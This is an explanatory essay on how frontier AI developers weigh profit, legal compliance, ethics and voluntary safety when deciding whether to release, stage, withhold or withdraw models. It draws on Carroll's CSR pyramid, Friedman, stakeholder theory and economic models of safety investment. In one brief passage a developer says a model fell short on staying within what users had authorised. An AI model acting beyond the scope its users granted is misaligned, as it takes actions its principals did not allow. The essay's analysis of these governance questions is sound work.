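# How AI developers rank profit, legal compliance, ethics and voluntary safety in deployment decisions

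## The deployment decision and the four kinds of reason behind it

The deployment decision is an AI developer's choice of who may use a newly trained model, when, and on what terms. It matters most at frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. These include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Their models earn money but can also hurt people who never bought them, for instance by helping an attacker find flaws in a hospital's software.

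Four kinds of reason bear on the deployment decision: the company's finances, the law, what the company owes to other people, and good works it isn't obliged to do. The management scholar Archie Carroll drew this division in 1979 for companies in general. People disagree about how AI developers rank the four, partly because they use the word "rank" loosely.

### What a developer chooses between

In a full release, anyone may use the model, usually for a fee. OpenAI fully released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the price for developers as $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $40 per million it produces. A full release can still come with safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale two months earlier, and OpenAI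 released it broadly after strengthening its protections against harmful use.

How much control the developer keeps depends on the form of access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A developer that serves the model through its own interface can monitor how people use it and cut off their access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this arrangement to earlier work on "structured access". A developer loses this control over use once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the caution by saying, "Once weights are out, they can't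 be pulled back" (Silicon UK, *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*).

A staged release adds users in steps, while a restricted release is limited to a chosen group. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), ruled out general availability for the model. In June the company released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners.

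It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is delaying a model or withholding it, because the difference depends on whether the developer still intends to release it. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Beaumont (2026) reported a delay in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a choice not to release. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the earlier version as scrapped.

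Withdrawal means removing access to a model already in use. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer on 12 June 2026, three days after launching them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the date access returned.

The remaining option is internal use, which often runs alongside the others. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, and GPT-4 for roughly six months before its launch. A company may therefore be using a model to write code and run experiments while the public has no access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix a released model, and that internal use has no such outside check. Developers can also set limits on internal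 use. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research into future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The four kinds of reason

Economic reasons concern the company's income and survival. *A Three-Dimensional Conceptual Model of Corporate Performance* (Carroll, 1979) treats producing what society wants and selling it at a profit as a company's most basic responsibility. For a frontier developer, the economic pressure is mostly to release soon. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), written during that September's dispute over slowing AI down, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. To earn a profit on such sums, a developer has to stay ahead of its competitors.

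Legal reasons come from statutes, regulations and government orders. The June 2026 withdrawal, for example, followed a US government order that used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. It complied with the order while disputing the grounds for it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

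Ethical reasons concern conduct that society expects of a company but that isn't written into law. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Chief executive Dario Amodei delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which found the model less capable than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The company's duty to the potential victims of such a weapon, who need not be its customers or shareholders, is ethical in Carroll's sense.

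Discretionary reasons apply to actions that people would welcome but that a company has no duty to take. Alongside Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source software organisations. Few people would have accused it of wrongdoing if it had kept the money. This is roughly Carroll's test, under which a company is not unethical for leaving a discretionary act undone. People disagree about how the test applies to AI safety, since one critic may regard a precaution as a duty and another may regard it as generosity.

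"Voluntary safety" means testing, safeguards, delay or disclosure that no law requires. The reasons for it are not necessarily discretionary, since a developer may take a voluntary precaution because it has a duty to others or because the precaution is profitable.

### One act, several possible reasons

Carroll gave the example of a manufacturer that decides to make safe toys and so meets its economic, legal and ethical responsibilities at once. He meant the categories to identify the main motive behind an act, without denying that it could have others.

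Suppose a developer finishes a model and spends another month testing it. The reason is economic if the testers are looking for faults that would drive away business customers and reduce revenue. The reason is legal if a statute requires the testing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set no minimum standard for a developer's plan for managing risk, but, as Delaney and colleagues explain, they require the developer to follow whatever plan it has described. A developer whose plan includes a month of testing is therefore legally required to do it. The reason is ethical if the testers are checking whether the model would help a novice culture a pathogen, and are doing so to protect the people at risk. The reason is discretionary if the developer has met all these duties and uses the month to build tests that other companies can use for free.

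The four months look identical from outside. Withholding a model is just as ambiguous, because a company may do it out of caution or to protect a trade secret. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would help their competitors.

### Three meanings of "rank"

Suppose a developer scores three options out of 10 for how well they serve each kind of reason. The scores here are invented. The last column shows each option's total after multiplying the economic score by 4, the legal by 3, the ethical by 2 and the discretionary by 1.

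| Option | Economic | Legal | Ethical | Discretionary | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 61 |
| Staged release | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 67 |
| Withholding | 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 58 |

Ranking economic reasons first can mean following a strict order, in which the developer compares the options on economic score alone and considers the next kind of reason only to break a tie. Releasing now wins under this rule because its economic score is 9, while the other two options score 6 and 1. It would still win if its ethical score fell from 3 to 0.

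Ranking can also mean weighting. Every reason counts, but some count more than others, so a large gain on a light reason can outweigh a small loss on a heavy one. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the staged release scores highest, at 24 + 24 + 14 + 5 = 67. If the other weights stay fixed, release now wins only if the economic weight rises from 4 to above 6, and withholding wins only if it falls below 2.2. A company can therefore truthfully say that profit counts more than any other reason and still not choose immediate release, the most profitable option.

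A floor is a minimum score that an option must reach before the developer compares anything else. An ethical floor of 8 rules out release now (3) and the staged release (7), which leaves withholding, however poor its economic score. If the floor is 7, the staged release also qualifies, and the developer chooses it because its economic score is 6 and withholding's is 1. Since a one-point difference on the ethical scale can change the decision, the people who set the floor and score the options have a great deal of power over the outcome.

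Floors can protect profit too. *Carroll's Pyramid of CSR*, a later restatement of the four-part scheme, describes economic performance as a "baseline requirement" because a company that fails financially can meet no other responsibility. In the example, an economic floor of 5 rules out withholding the model, so a developer that then puts ethics strictly first will choose the staged release. This developer is sincere about ethics, but it will never withhold a model if doing so would make the company fail.

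Executives switch between these meanings. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, which describes a floor. In the same statement, as CBS News reported it, Jain spoke of a "trade off" between staying within scope and not giving up too easily on a task, which implies weighting. The two are compatible if OpenAI weighs one quality against another only once a model meets the bar, but it is unclear from the statement whether it does.

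### Stated and revealed priorities

A stated priority is an order of importance that a company or its staff declare, while a revealed priority is one that an observer infers from what the company does when its reasons conflict. Amodei (2026) stated a priority in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* when he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also wrote that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances.

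Such claims can be tested only when the reasons conflict. If the table had a fourth option that scored 10 on everything, a developer would choose it under a strict order, any set of weights or any floor, so the choice would reveal nothing about the developer's ranking. Much of what companies present as responsible conduct may be like this, since a safer product is often a better one to sell.

Even when the reasons conflict, a decision may rule out only some ways of ranking them. If the developer in the example chooses the staged release, an observer can rule out a strict economic order and an ethical floor of 8. The weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 remain possible, as does either an ethical floor of 7 with profit deciding among the options that meet it, or an economic floor of 5 with ethics deciding among them.

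What a decision shows about a developer's priorities also depends on the size of the sacrifice. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet while rivals were rushing out their own models and while Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. This is decent evidence that the company would accept a week's delay to get an answer about biological weapons, but no evidence that it would accept a year's. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic chose not to release the first Claude, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* judged that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But the decision shows only how Anthropic weighed the losses it expected, and nobody that summer had seen how popular ChatGPT would become.

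Sometimes it is unclear whether safety and profit conflicted at all, because a delay can be a sacrifice, a selling point, or some of each. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions), and described the setbacks as costly. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not prove that investors liked the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the hostile newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, that Anthropic's prospectus had already listed a delay to training among the risks to investors, and that no outsider could check the original date.

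A company's reasons for obeying the law are no easier to identify. If it follows an order it thinks is mistaken, it may do so because it respects the law as such, or because it has weighed the consequences of defying the order.

Researchers have therefore studied developers' priorities in several ways. Economic models calculate how much a profit-seeking developer would invest in safety under given assumptions. Forced-choice questionnaires give managers a limited number of points to divide among answers, which makes them rank their priorities. Controlled experiments put people in an artificial conflict between priorities and record what they do. In surveys and interviews, people who build AI report which reasons win inside their companies. Charters, company law and published safety frameworks set out priorities in writing, some of them binding. Independent scorecards of what companies publish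 and do, and figures on the computing power, staff and time they give to safety, are more direct evidence of conduct. Histories of single decisions come closest to showing which priorities developers act on, though there are few of them and the motives are open to argument. Finally, when a voluntary practice becomes law, observers can compare what developers did before and after it was required.

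## Four-domain models of corporate responsibility and their use for AI

In 1979 Carroll defined a company's social responsibility as the "economic, legal, ethical, and discretionary expectations that society has of organizations" at a given time. Under this definition, a company can't decide alone what it owes. In his 2016 review, *Carroll's Pyramid of CSR*, he accepts that the content of each of the four categories may change over time, so people may now demand a precaution that seemed generous ten years ago.

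In *The Pyramid of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Carroll (1991) later put the four kinds of responsibility in order and drew them as a pyramid. Economic responsibility is at the base, followed by legal, ethical and philanthropic responsibility, the last of which he had previously called discretionary.

### What the pyramid's order means

Profit is at the base of Carroll's pyramid because a company that fails cannot meet any other responsibility. Carroll compared profit to the footings of a building. The 2016 review also ranks the levels by how strongly society insists on them. Society requires companies to be profitable and obey the law, expects them to behave ethically, and would like them to be good corporate citizens.

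Carroll wrote in 2016 that companies should meet all four responsibilities in the pyramid simultaneously, and that the position of each one shows only how basic it is to a company's existence. He rejected reading the pyramid as a sequence in which a company first secures its profits, then complies with the law, and then turns to ethics with whatever is left.

On that account, the pyramid is closest to a set of minimum requirements, one for each kind of reason, rather than a strict order or a set of weights. In the invented example of three release options, the staged release scores 6 for economic reasons, 8 for legal, 7 for ethical and 5 for discretionary. If the minimum score is 5 on every scale, only the staged release qualifies, since releasing now scores 3 on ethics and withholding scores 1 on economics. If the minimum is 6, no option qualifies, and Carroll gives no rule for that case.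 He accepts that trade-offs "inevitably arise" and observes that how a company balances them largely defines its CSR orientation, the relative weight its managers give to the four domains.

He does give reasons to think such cases are rarer than they look. According to the "business case" for CSR, spending on ethics can pay for itself by reducing risks, improving a company's reputation or giving it an edge over competitors. This argument applies to an AI developer's tests for faults its customers would notice, but it doesn't obviously apply to tests for dangers to third parties, who might never find out which company's model was involved.

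### Whether profit belongs at the base

In 1995 the management scholars Kang and Wood argued that placing economic responsibility before law and ethics makes companies more likely to sacrifice social welfare for economic ends, according to *A reconstruction of Carroll's pyramid of corporate social responsibility* (Baden, 2016). Baden also draws on them to argue that if a company can't make a profit without breaking legal or ethical norms, society would be better off if it weren't in business.

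Carroll's survival argument doesn't resolve this. A bankrupt company can't pay its staff, fund research or give to charity, so survival does come before duties of that sort. But a company doesn't need to survive to meet a duty not to harm people, because once it has closed it does no further harm. If a developer could stay solvent only by releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, its collapse before the release would protect the public from that model. The survival argument also gives no reason to prefer more profit once a company has enough income to pay its bills and keep its investors.

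A frontier developer could strengthen Carroll's case by arguing that if a careful company fails, less careful rivals may take over its customers and staff, and the public may face the same dangers or worse. Kang and Wood's objection is weaker against this argument, because the company's failure would not end the harm. But the argument relies on a prediction about competitors that the developer has an obvious interest in believing, and any company that thinks itself slightly better than its rivals could make it.

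Carroll's survival argument rarely applies to a single deployment decision. A developer that gives up a release usually loses income and market position, but the argument applies only if that loss threatens the company's existence. Anthropic survived almost three weeks without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Carroll and his critics agree on more than their dispute suggests. Carroll asks companies to meet all four responsibilities together, so a company that profits only through wrongdoing fails his test as well. Baden, drawing on a survey as well as moral argument, ranks the responsibilities as ethical, legal, economic and philanthropic. Under that ranking, such a company should stop, whereas Carroll's pyramid includes no such rule. She also doubts that Carroll's explanations can outweigh the pyramid diagram itself, which appears in almost every textbook on the subject with profit at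 the base.

Part of the problem is that people use the pyramid both to describe companies and to advise them. Carroll's review mentions Wayne Visser's argument that in developing countries philanthropy comes second, ahead of law and ethics. Visser's argument is about where companies put their emphasis, so it could be true even if Baden is right about where they ought to put it. *Building Blocks for Alternative Four-Dimensional Pyramids of Corporate Social Responsibilities* (2016) describes the choice and ordering of the levels as an important point of criticism of the pyramid's economic foundation.

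### Three overlapping circles

Schwartz and Carroll (2003), in *Corporate Social Responsibility*, redrew Carroll's scheme as three overlapping circles for economic, legal and ethical responsibilities. The circles form seven categories: three for acts with one kind of reason, three for acts with two, and one for acts with all three. No circle sits above another, so the diagram no longer suggests that profit comes first.

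Schwartz and Carroll dropped philanthropy as a separate domain and treated it as ethical, economic or both, depending on the motive. One reason was that "responsibility" is an odd name for something a company is free not to do. Gifts are also hard to tell apart from ethical conduct in practice, and companies often give for commercial reasons.

The overlapping circles suit AI safety better than the pyramid in one respect, because companies often take a precaution for several reasons. If Anthropic postponed its next training run in November 2026 both to reduce the danger and to reassure its customers, the decision belongs where the economic and ethical circles overlap. Its compliance with the June export order, which it disputed, belongs in the legal circle and perhaps also in the economic one, because defying a government is expensive. But an observer has to know the company's motives to place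 either act.

The circles are also less helpful when responsibilities conflict. *Ethics in the three-domain model of corporate social responsibility* (Fisher, 2005) notes the claim that companies should satisfy all three kinds of responsibility wherever possible. When they can't, the circles give managers little guidance because they don't rank the responsibilities.

### A pyramid for AI systems

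In *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms*, Cheng, Varshney and Liu (2021) adapted Carroll's pyramid to AI, writing mainly for engineers and researchers. They kept four levels but assigned the responsibilities to AI systems instead of companies and replaced "economic" at the base with "functional".

| Level | Carroll's demand on a company | Cheng and colleagues' demand on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
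| Base | Be profitable | Perform in line with profit maximisation, efficiency and other performance measures |
| Second | Obey laws and regulations | Meet at least the minimum legal requirements |
| Third | Do what is just and fair, and avoid harm | Follow ethical norms, and prevent or reduce harm to users, the environment and others |
| Top | Be a good corporate citizen | Help with problems such as cancer and climate change |

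Cheng and colleagues are firmer than Carroll about conflicts between the levels. They write that a system's ethical performance "cannot be compromised" for the sake of its functional responsibilities. This makes ethics a minimum requirement, even though function is at the bottom of their diagram. The requirement is hard to reconcile with their aim that responsible algorithms should keep "meeting and exceeding business objectives". For example, a recommendation system that earns the most by keeping vulnerable users online all night can't meet both the ethical requirement and the business aim.

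The word "functional" also covers both whether a system works and whether it makes money for its owner, and a system can do one without the other. Claude Mythos Preview worked extremely well at finding software flaws, so Anthropic did not sell it to the general public.

Applying the pyramid to a system instead of a company also leaves out decisions about who may use the system and when. An engineer can test both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for harmful answers, but Anthropic decided which customers to trust with the less protected Mythos 5. A list of the system's duties doesn't cover that decision, the staff and computing power that a company gives to safety, or what the company tells regulators. A system also can't compensate anyone for harm. Engineers can still use the AI pyramid as a checklist for what they build, but it can't show how a developer ranks its reasons for releasing a model.

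Assigning responsibility to systems also risks leaving no person responsible. Pazdera (2026), in *Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this happening in companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Managers come to rely on the model's output, technical teams treat ethical questions as technical ones, and boards often lack the knowledge to supervise them. Theories of corporate responsibility assume that an organisation can explain its choices to the people affected. Pazdera argues that this is much harder when the reasons are statistical and many people and machines contributed to the choice. Deployment decisions are usually easier to trace to a person. For instance, Anthropic's chief executive decided to delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

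### Whether voluntary safety is charity or a duty

Carroll's pyramid fits AI worst at the top level, where he had in mind gifts of money, donated products and staff who volunteer in their communities. Voluntary AI safety, by contrast, mostly limits harm from the developer's own product.

Carroll's own text suggests that checking a model for dangerous uses belongs at the ethical level. His 2016 review includes among a company's ethical obligations a duty "to avoid or minimize harm to all the stakeholders" with whom it interacts. Read strictly, that wording may not cover a hospital patient whose records are stolen in a cyberattack that used the developer's model, but the pyramid's label for the ethical level is to avoid harm, with no such limit. His test for discretionary acts gives the same result, since many people would call a developer unethical if it never checked whether its model could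 help someone culture a pathogen.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, offers some evidence about these expectations. It used a Delphi study, which collects experts' judgements over several rounds, to rate how responsible specialised AI developers are for each risk. The mean rating was 4.7 for weapons and cyberattacks and 4.8 for problems of capability and robustness, both in the category "Primary". Discrimination (4.1) and fraud (4.0) were in the category "High". These are experts' opinions, whereas Carroll's standard is what society expects. But people who hold a developer primarily responsible for a danger are unlikely to regard its precautions as philanthropy.

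Whether a developer classes safety as ethical or discretionary can change its decision. Suppose that a precaution lowers its economic score by 2 points and raises its safety score by 6. If economic reasons have a weight of 4, the economic loss counts as 8. The safety gain counts as 12 if safety is ethical, with a weight of 2, but only 6 if it is discretionary, with a weight of 1. The developer therefore takes the precaution only if it regards safety as an ethical duty.

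The limit of this duty is harder to define. No amount of testing reduces the risk from a capable model to zero, so a developer could argue that its duty ends after one month of tests and that a second month is voluntary. It could add that the danger is uncertain, that a criminal who misuses the model bears most of the blame, and that delay also does harm, for example to a hospital whose security staff would have used the model to find flaws before attackers did. A critic would reply that the developer can foresee the misuse, controls access to the model and collects the revenue, while the people at risk had no say. This is a good argument that the developer owes some testing, but it doesn't establish how much, and society has had little time to form an expectation about that.

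Some acts belong to different domains depending on the facts. Anthropic's gift to open-source software organisations looks like philanthropy. But if models like Mythos Preview leave volunteer programmers with more attacks to repel and more faults to fix, the gift starts to look like partial compensation for work the company helped to create.

Radavoi (2025), in *Preserving human relevance, as a new social responsibility of business*, cites a common view that CSR goes beyond both legal compliance and philanthropy. He argues that companies have a greater responsibility in AI than in other fields because the possible damage is greater and the law lags behind the technology. He proposes that they adopt a new principle, voluntary at first, of preserving the relevance of human beings. He chose "relevance" over "centrality", a popular term in AI policy, because he thinks companies' focus on profit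 calls for a less stringent standard than the state's. The principle is too general to help a developer decide how long to test a model.

Brown, Harmon and Yaacoub (2025), in *Enhancing the EU AI Act with CSR*, urge companies to practise "anticipatory compliance", or starting early on what future AI rules may demand. They sort theories of CSR into four families, centred on shareholders' economic interests, on law and social demands, on ethical duties to stakeholders, and on the responsible use of power. They expect companies new to AI to mostly favour the second family, under which a business meets its responsibility to the extent that it complies with AI regulations. Anticipatory compliance is hard to assign to one domain, because a developer that tests a model to get ahead of a coming statute is acting voluntarily but for a legal reason. Both papers argue from theory and law, so they are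 evidence of what scholars want from companies, not of what AI developers put first.

### Shareholders and stakeholders

Suppose a developer has finished all the tests that the law and its customers require. Its managers are considering another month of testing, which would reduce revenue, to make sure the model won't help attackers break into hospitals. Under Carroll's model, the extra testing is probably an ethical responsibility, and the managers should find a way to do it while keeping the company profitable. Two rival theories describe the decision differently.

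Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that managers are employees of the owners and should run the business as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In an example close to AI safety, he argued that a manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or staff and deciding how to use the proceeds. Friedman thought such taxing and spending should be left to governments, which answer to voters. He also doubted that skill at running a company makes anyone an expert on social problems, and he expected shareholders to dismiss managers who tried to solve them at the company's expense.

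On this view the extra month is wrong unless it serves the company's interests or the owners want it, and they may well want it. Friedman allowed that people can set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital or a school. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its managers can argue that investors knew this when they bought their shares, and so agreed to have their money spent on things like the month of testing. Friedman also expected companies to follow "ethical custom" while seeking profit, so testing would become a requirement if custom came to condemn untested releases.

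His case is weakest where the harm falls on outsiders. He defended free markets by arguing that everyone who takes part in an exchange does so voluntarily and benefits from it. The patients of a hospital that attackers shut down with the model took no part in its sale. If spending shareholders' money on the patients' safety is a tax that managers were not elected to impose, then managers were not elected to impose the risk of an untested model on the patients either.

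Friedman would leave such external costs to the law. He rejected the objection that some problems are too urgent for slow political processes, arguing that people who have failed to persuade a majority should not get their way by undemocratic means. But a legislature may fail to act on a danger because nobody outside the company knows about it. Brown and colleagues list this gap in knowledge between developers and regulators among the limits of AI regulation. The gap also weakens Friedman's point about expertise, since a developer may understand the dangers of its own model better than any official.

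Company law can be more permissive than Friedman's view. In Australia, Ireland and South Africa, which traditionally put shareholders first, the statutes on directors' duties don't mention other stakeholders. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that directors there don't have to consider employees' interests when adopting AI, but are free to do so.

Stakeholder theory starts from everyone who can affect a company's activities or be affected by them. *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"* (Freeman, Wicks and Parmar, 2004) rejects the "separation thesis", the assumption that economics and ethics can be neatly divided. It treats profit as the result of creating value for customers, staff, suppliers, communities and investors together, not as what drives that process. Shareholders' rights can't excuse violating the rights of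 others. The developer's managers would therefore consider the hospital's patients from the start and look for a release that serves both them and the customers. They might give the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

This challenges Carroll as well as Friedman. If economics and ethics can't be separated, ranking them encourages managers to treat ethics as outside the business. An essay on BBVA OpenMind concludes that stakeholder theory makes a separate idea of corporate social responsibility "probably superfluous".

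The theory works less well when interests conflict. Freeman and colleagues write that managers must resolve conflicts so that stakeholders don't leave the deal or turn to politics for protection. Customers and staff can leave, but the hospital's patients never joined the deal and may never learn which model the attackers used, so managers have little to fear from them.

Sundaram and Inkpen, in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”: A Reply* (2004), defended maximising shareholder value and complained that their critics offered no alternative that evidence could support. The complaint applies to the extra month of tests, because telling managers to create value for everyone doesn't tell them how many weeks of testing are too many. Freeman and colleagues hold that stakeholders' interests must align at some level, in which case a careful developer should also be profitable.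 Whether it is depends on how much of the harm from its products also falls on the developer, through lost customers, lawsuits or new regulation.

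## Economic models of how much safety a profit-seeking developer buys

A developer that cared only about profit would still pay for some safety. Economic models help show how much, which makes it easier to tell when safety spending is evidence of other motives.

### Why safety can be profitable

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) several ways an unsafe product can cost its maker money. Customers may pay less for it or refuse to buy it, damage to the company's reputation may reduce later sales, victims may sue, and governments may respond with burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has a selfish reason to be careful.

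Business customers may be especially cautious. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that decides how widely to use an AI system and how much to spend on cybersecurity. A more capable system does more useful work, but a breach also does more damage if the company has given the system wide access to data and authority to act. When breaches are very expensive, a more capable system can lead the company to use AI less. A developer that sells to hospitals may therefore earn more by making its systems easier to contain, although Choi's model doesn't include the developer's side of the sale.

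These pressures would produce the best amount of safety for society if markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm to expect. In practice, a buyer can't tell how dangerous a neural network is by inspecting it, and the developer may not know either. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, they won't pay more for the safe one.

Even well-informed customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars for a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Economists call such harm an external cost, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it unless the law makes them pay for it.

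Liability works only if it falls on the right company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, which holds that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should bear the loss. If several parties could each reduce the harm, any party that faces no loss will tend to do too little. An AI product may involve a model developer, a company that builds an application on the model, another that deploys it, and an employee who approves its actions. The employee may be liable for an error even when the designer of the faulty component is not.

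### When a delay pays

Suppose a developer has finished a model and could spend six more weeks testing and repairing it. The delay would cost $600 million and cut the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%. (The figures are invented.) That 2-point reduction saves the company an expected 2% of its own loss from an incident, so the saving exceeds the cost of the delay only if that loss would be more than $30 billion ($600 million ÷ 0.02).

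Now suppose an incident would cost society $50 billion, including the company's own loss. The delay then saves society an expected $1 billion. If the $600 million is also the full cost of the delay to society, waiting leaves society $400 million better off. The company's decision depends on how much of the $50 billion it would have to bear.

| Company's share of the loss | Company's own loss | Expected saving from delay | Company's net gain from delay |
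|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 billion | $200 million | −$400 million |
| 40% | $20 billion | $400 million | −$200 million |
| 60% | $30 billion | $600 million | 0 |
| 80% | $40 billion | $800 million | $200 million |
| 100% | $50 billion | $1 billion | $400 million |

A company that bears less than 60% of the loss releases at once, even though delay is better for society. If the company bears 40%, the law can make it indifferent between releasing and delaying by adding $10 billion in expected damages, and anything above that makes delay more profitable. But a developer worth $25 billion would release at once even if the law made it liable for the whole $50 billion, because bankruptcy would limit its loss to $25 billion.

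Competition adds a separate problem because, as Askell and colleagues explain, precautions cost more when there is an advantage in being first. An early leader can sign up customers who then find it inconvenient to switch, and can secure scarce chips and researchers before its rivals do. Suppose that some of the developer's customers leave for a rival during the six-week delay and never return, which costs the developer another $600 million. The delay now costs it $1.2 billion and pays only if its own loss from an incident would exceed $60 billion. Society's entire loss would be less than that, so even a company that bore the whole loss would release at once. Delay is still better for society if nothing else changes, because the second $600 million only moves from one company to another.

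Every developer can make the same calculation even if all would prefer a slower, safer pace, which Askell and colleagues describe as a collective action problem. They think companies are more likely to solve it if they trust each other and if a company loses little by being careful when others aren't. They also concede that being first may not be an advantage, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its experience. If so, developers have less reason to cut corners.

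Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. They make the assumption because other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, will rarely push against safety, so a purely profit-seeking company is a kind of "worst case scenario". They warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit may make them behave that way.

### A provider and the companies that build on its model

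Developers often sell access to their models to other businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one language model provider and several competing companies that use its product. In Tsoy's example, the companies are travel agencies that save money by using a chatbot for customer service, but the chatbot may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. In the main version of the economic model, the provider isn't liable for such accidents and suffers no loss of reputation. Its only reason to invest in safety is that a safer language model can earn higher fees.

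The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Next, each agency decides how much additional safety training to pay for, perhaps with its own data. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell. Each participant looks ahead to the later stages, so Tsoy solves the model backwards, starting with sales.

An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more. Each agency therefore has a target level of safety, which is higher when accidents cost more and lower when safety data costs more. The agency pays for whatever the provider hasn't already supplied. Suppose the target is 100 units. If the provider's training supplies 40, the agency adds 60. If the provider's training supplies 70, the agency adds only 30, and the total is still 100. Extra training by the provider therefore saves agencies money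 without making the chatbot safer, until the provider's training alone exceeds their target.

The provider may invest too little in safety because it pays for training before it negotiates with the agencies, and each negotiation then splits the gain from the model between the provider and the agency. With a flat subscription fee, the provider's share depends on its bargaining power. If it gets half, it will spend another dollar on safety only if that dollar is worth at least $2 to the agencies, although the industry as a whole would profit from any dollar worth more than $1. The agencies would be willing to pay for the additional safety together, but they have no way to do so because they negotiate separately. The provider invests even less if it charges by the amount of text processed, because such fees discourage agencies from using the model.

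Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies, generally leading them to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. When one agency makes its chatbot safer, part of its gain comes from customers it takes from the others. This part doesn't raise combined profit, but it still gives each agency a reason to invest.

Adding competitors doesn't always make the product safer. More agencies mean lower profits for each, so each invests less in safety. But the provider has more reason to invest when it has more customers, because the same training benefits all of them. With enough agencies, the provider may invest so much that the agencies add nothing.

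Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum level of safety never reduces investment in the model. But if the minimum is too strict, the agencies may stop using the chatbot or the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risk. The accidents in the economic model are fairly minor errors that each cost the agency money and become predictably rarer with more training data. An attack that uses an AI model to shut down a hospital doesn't fit, because it might cost the agencies nothing. The result is good evidence that profit can motivate spending on making a chatbot polite and accurate, but it doesn't show that profit will motivate spending on protection against rare disasters.

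### Whether customers or research should give up computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies catastrophe by modeling an AI lab that divides its computing power among serving customers, improving capabilities and improving safety. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI, but it limits how much service customers can lose and how late each advance can arrive. Any extra computing power for safety research must be taken from serving customers or from capability research.

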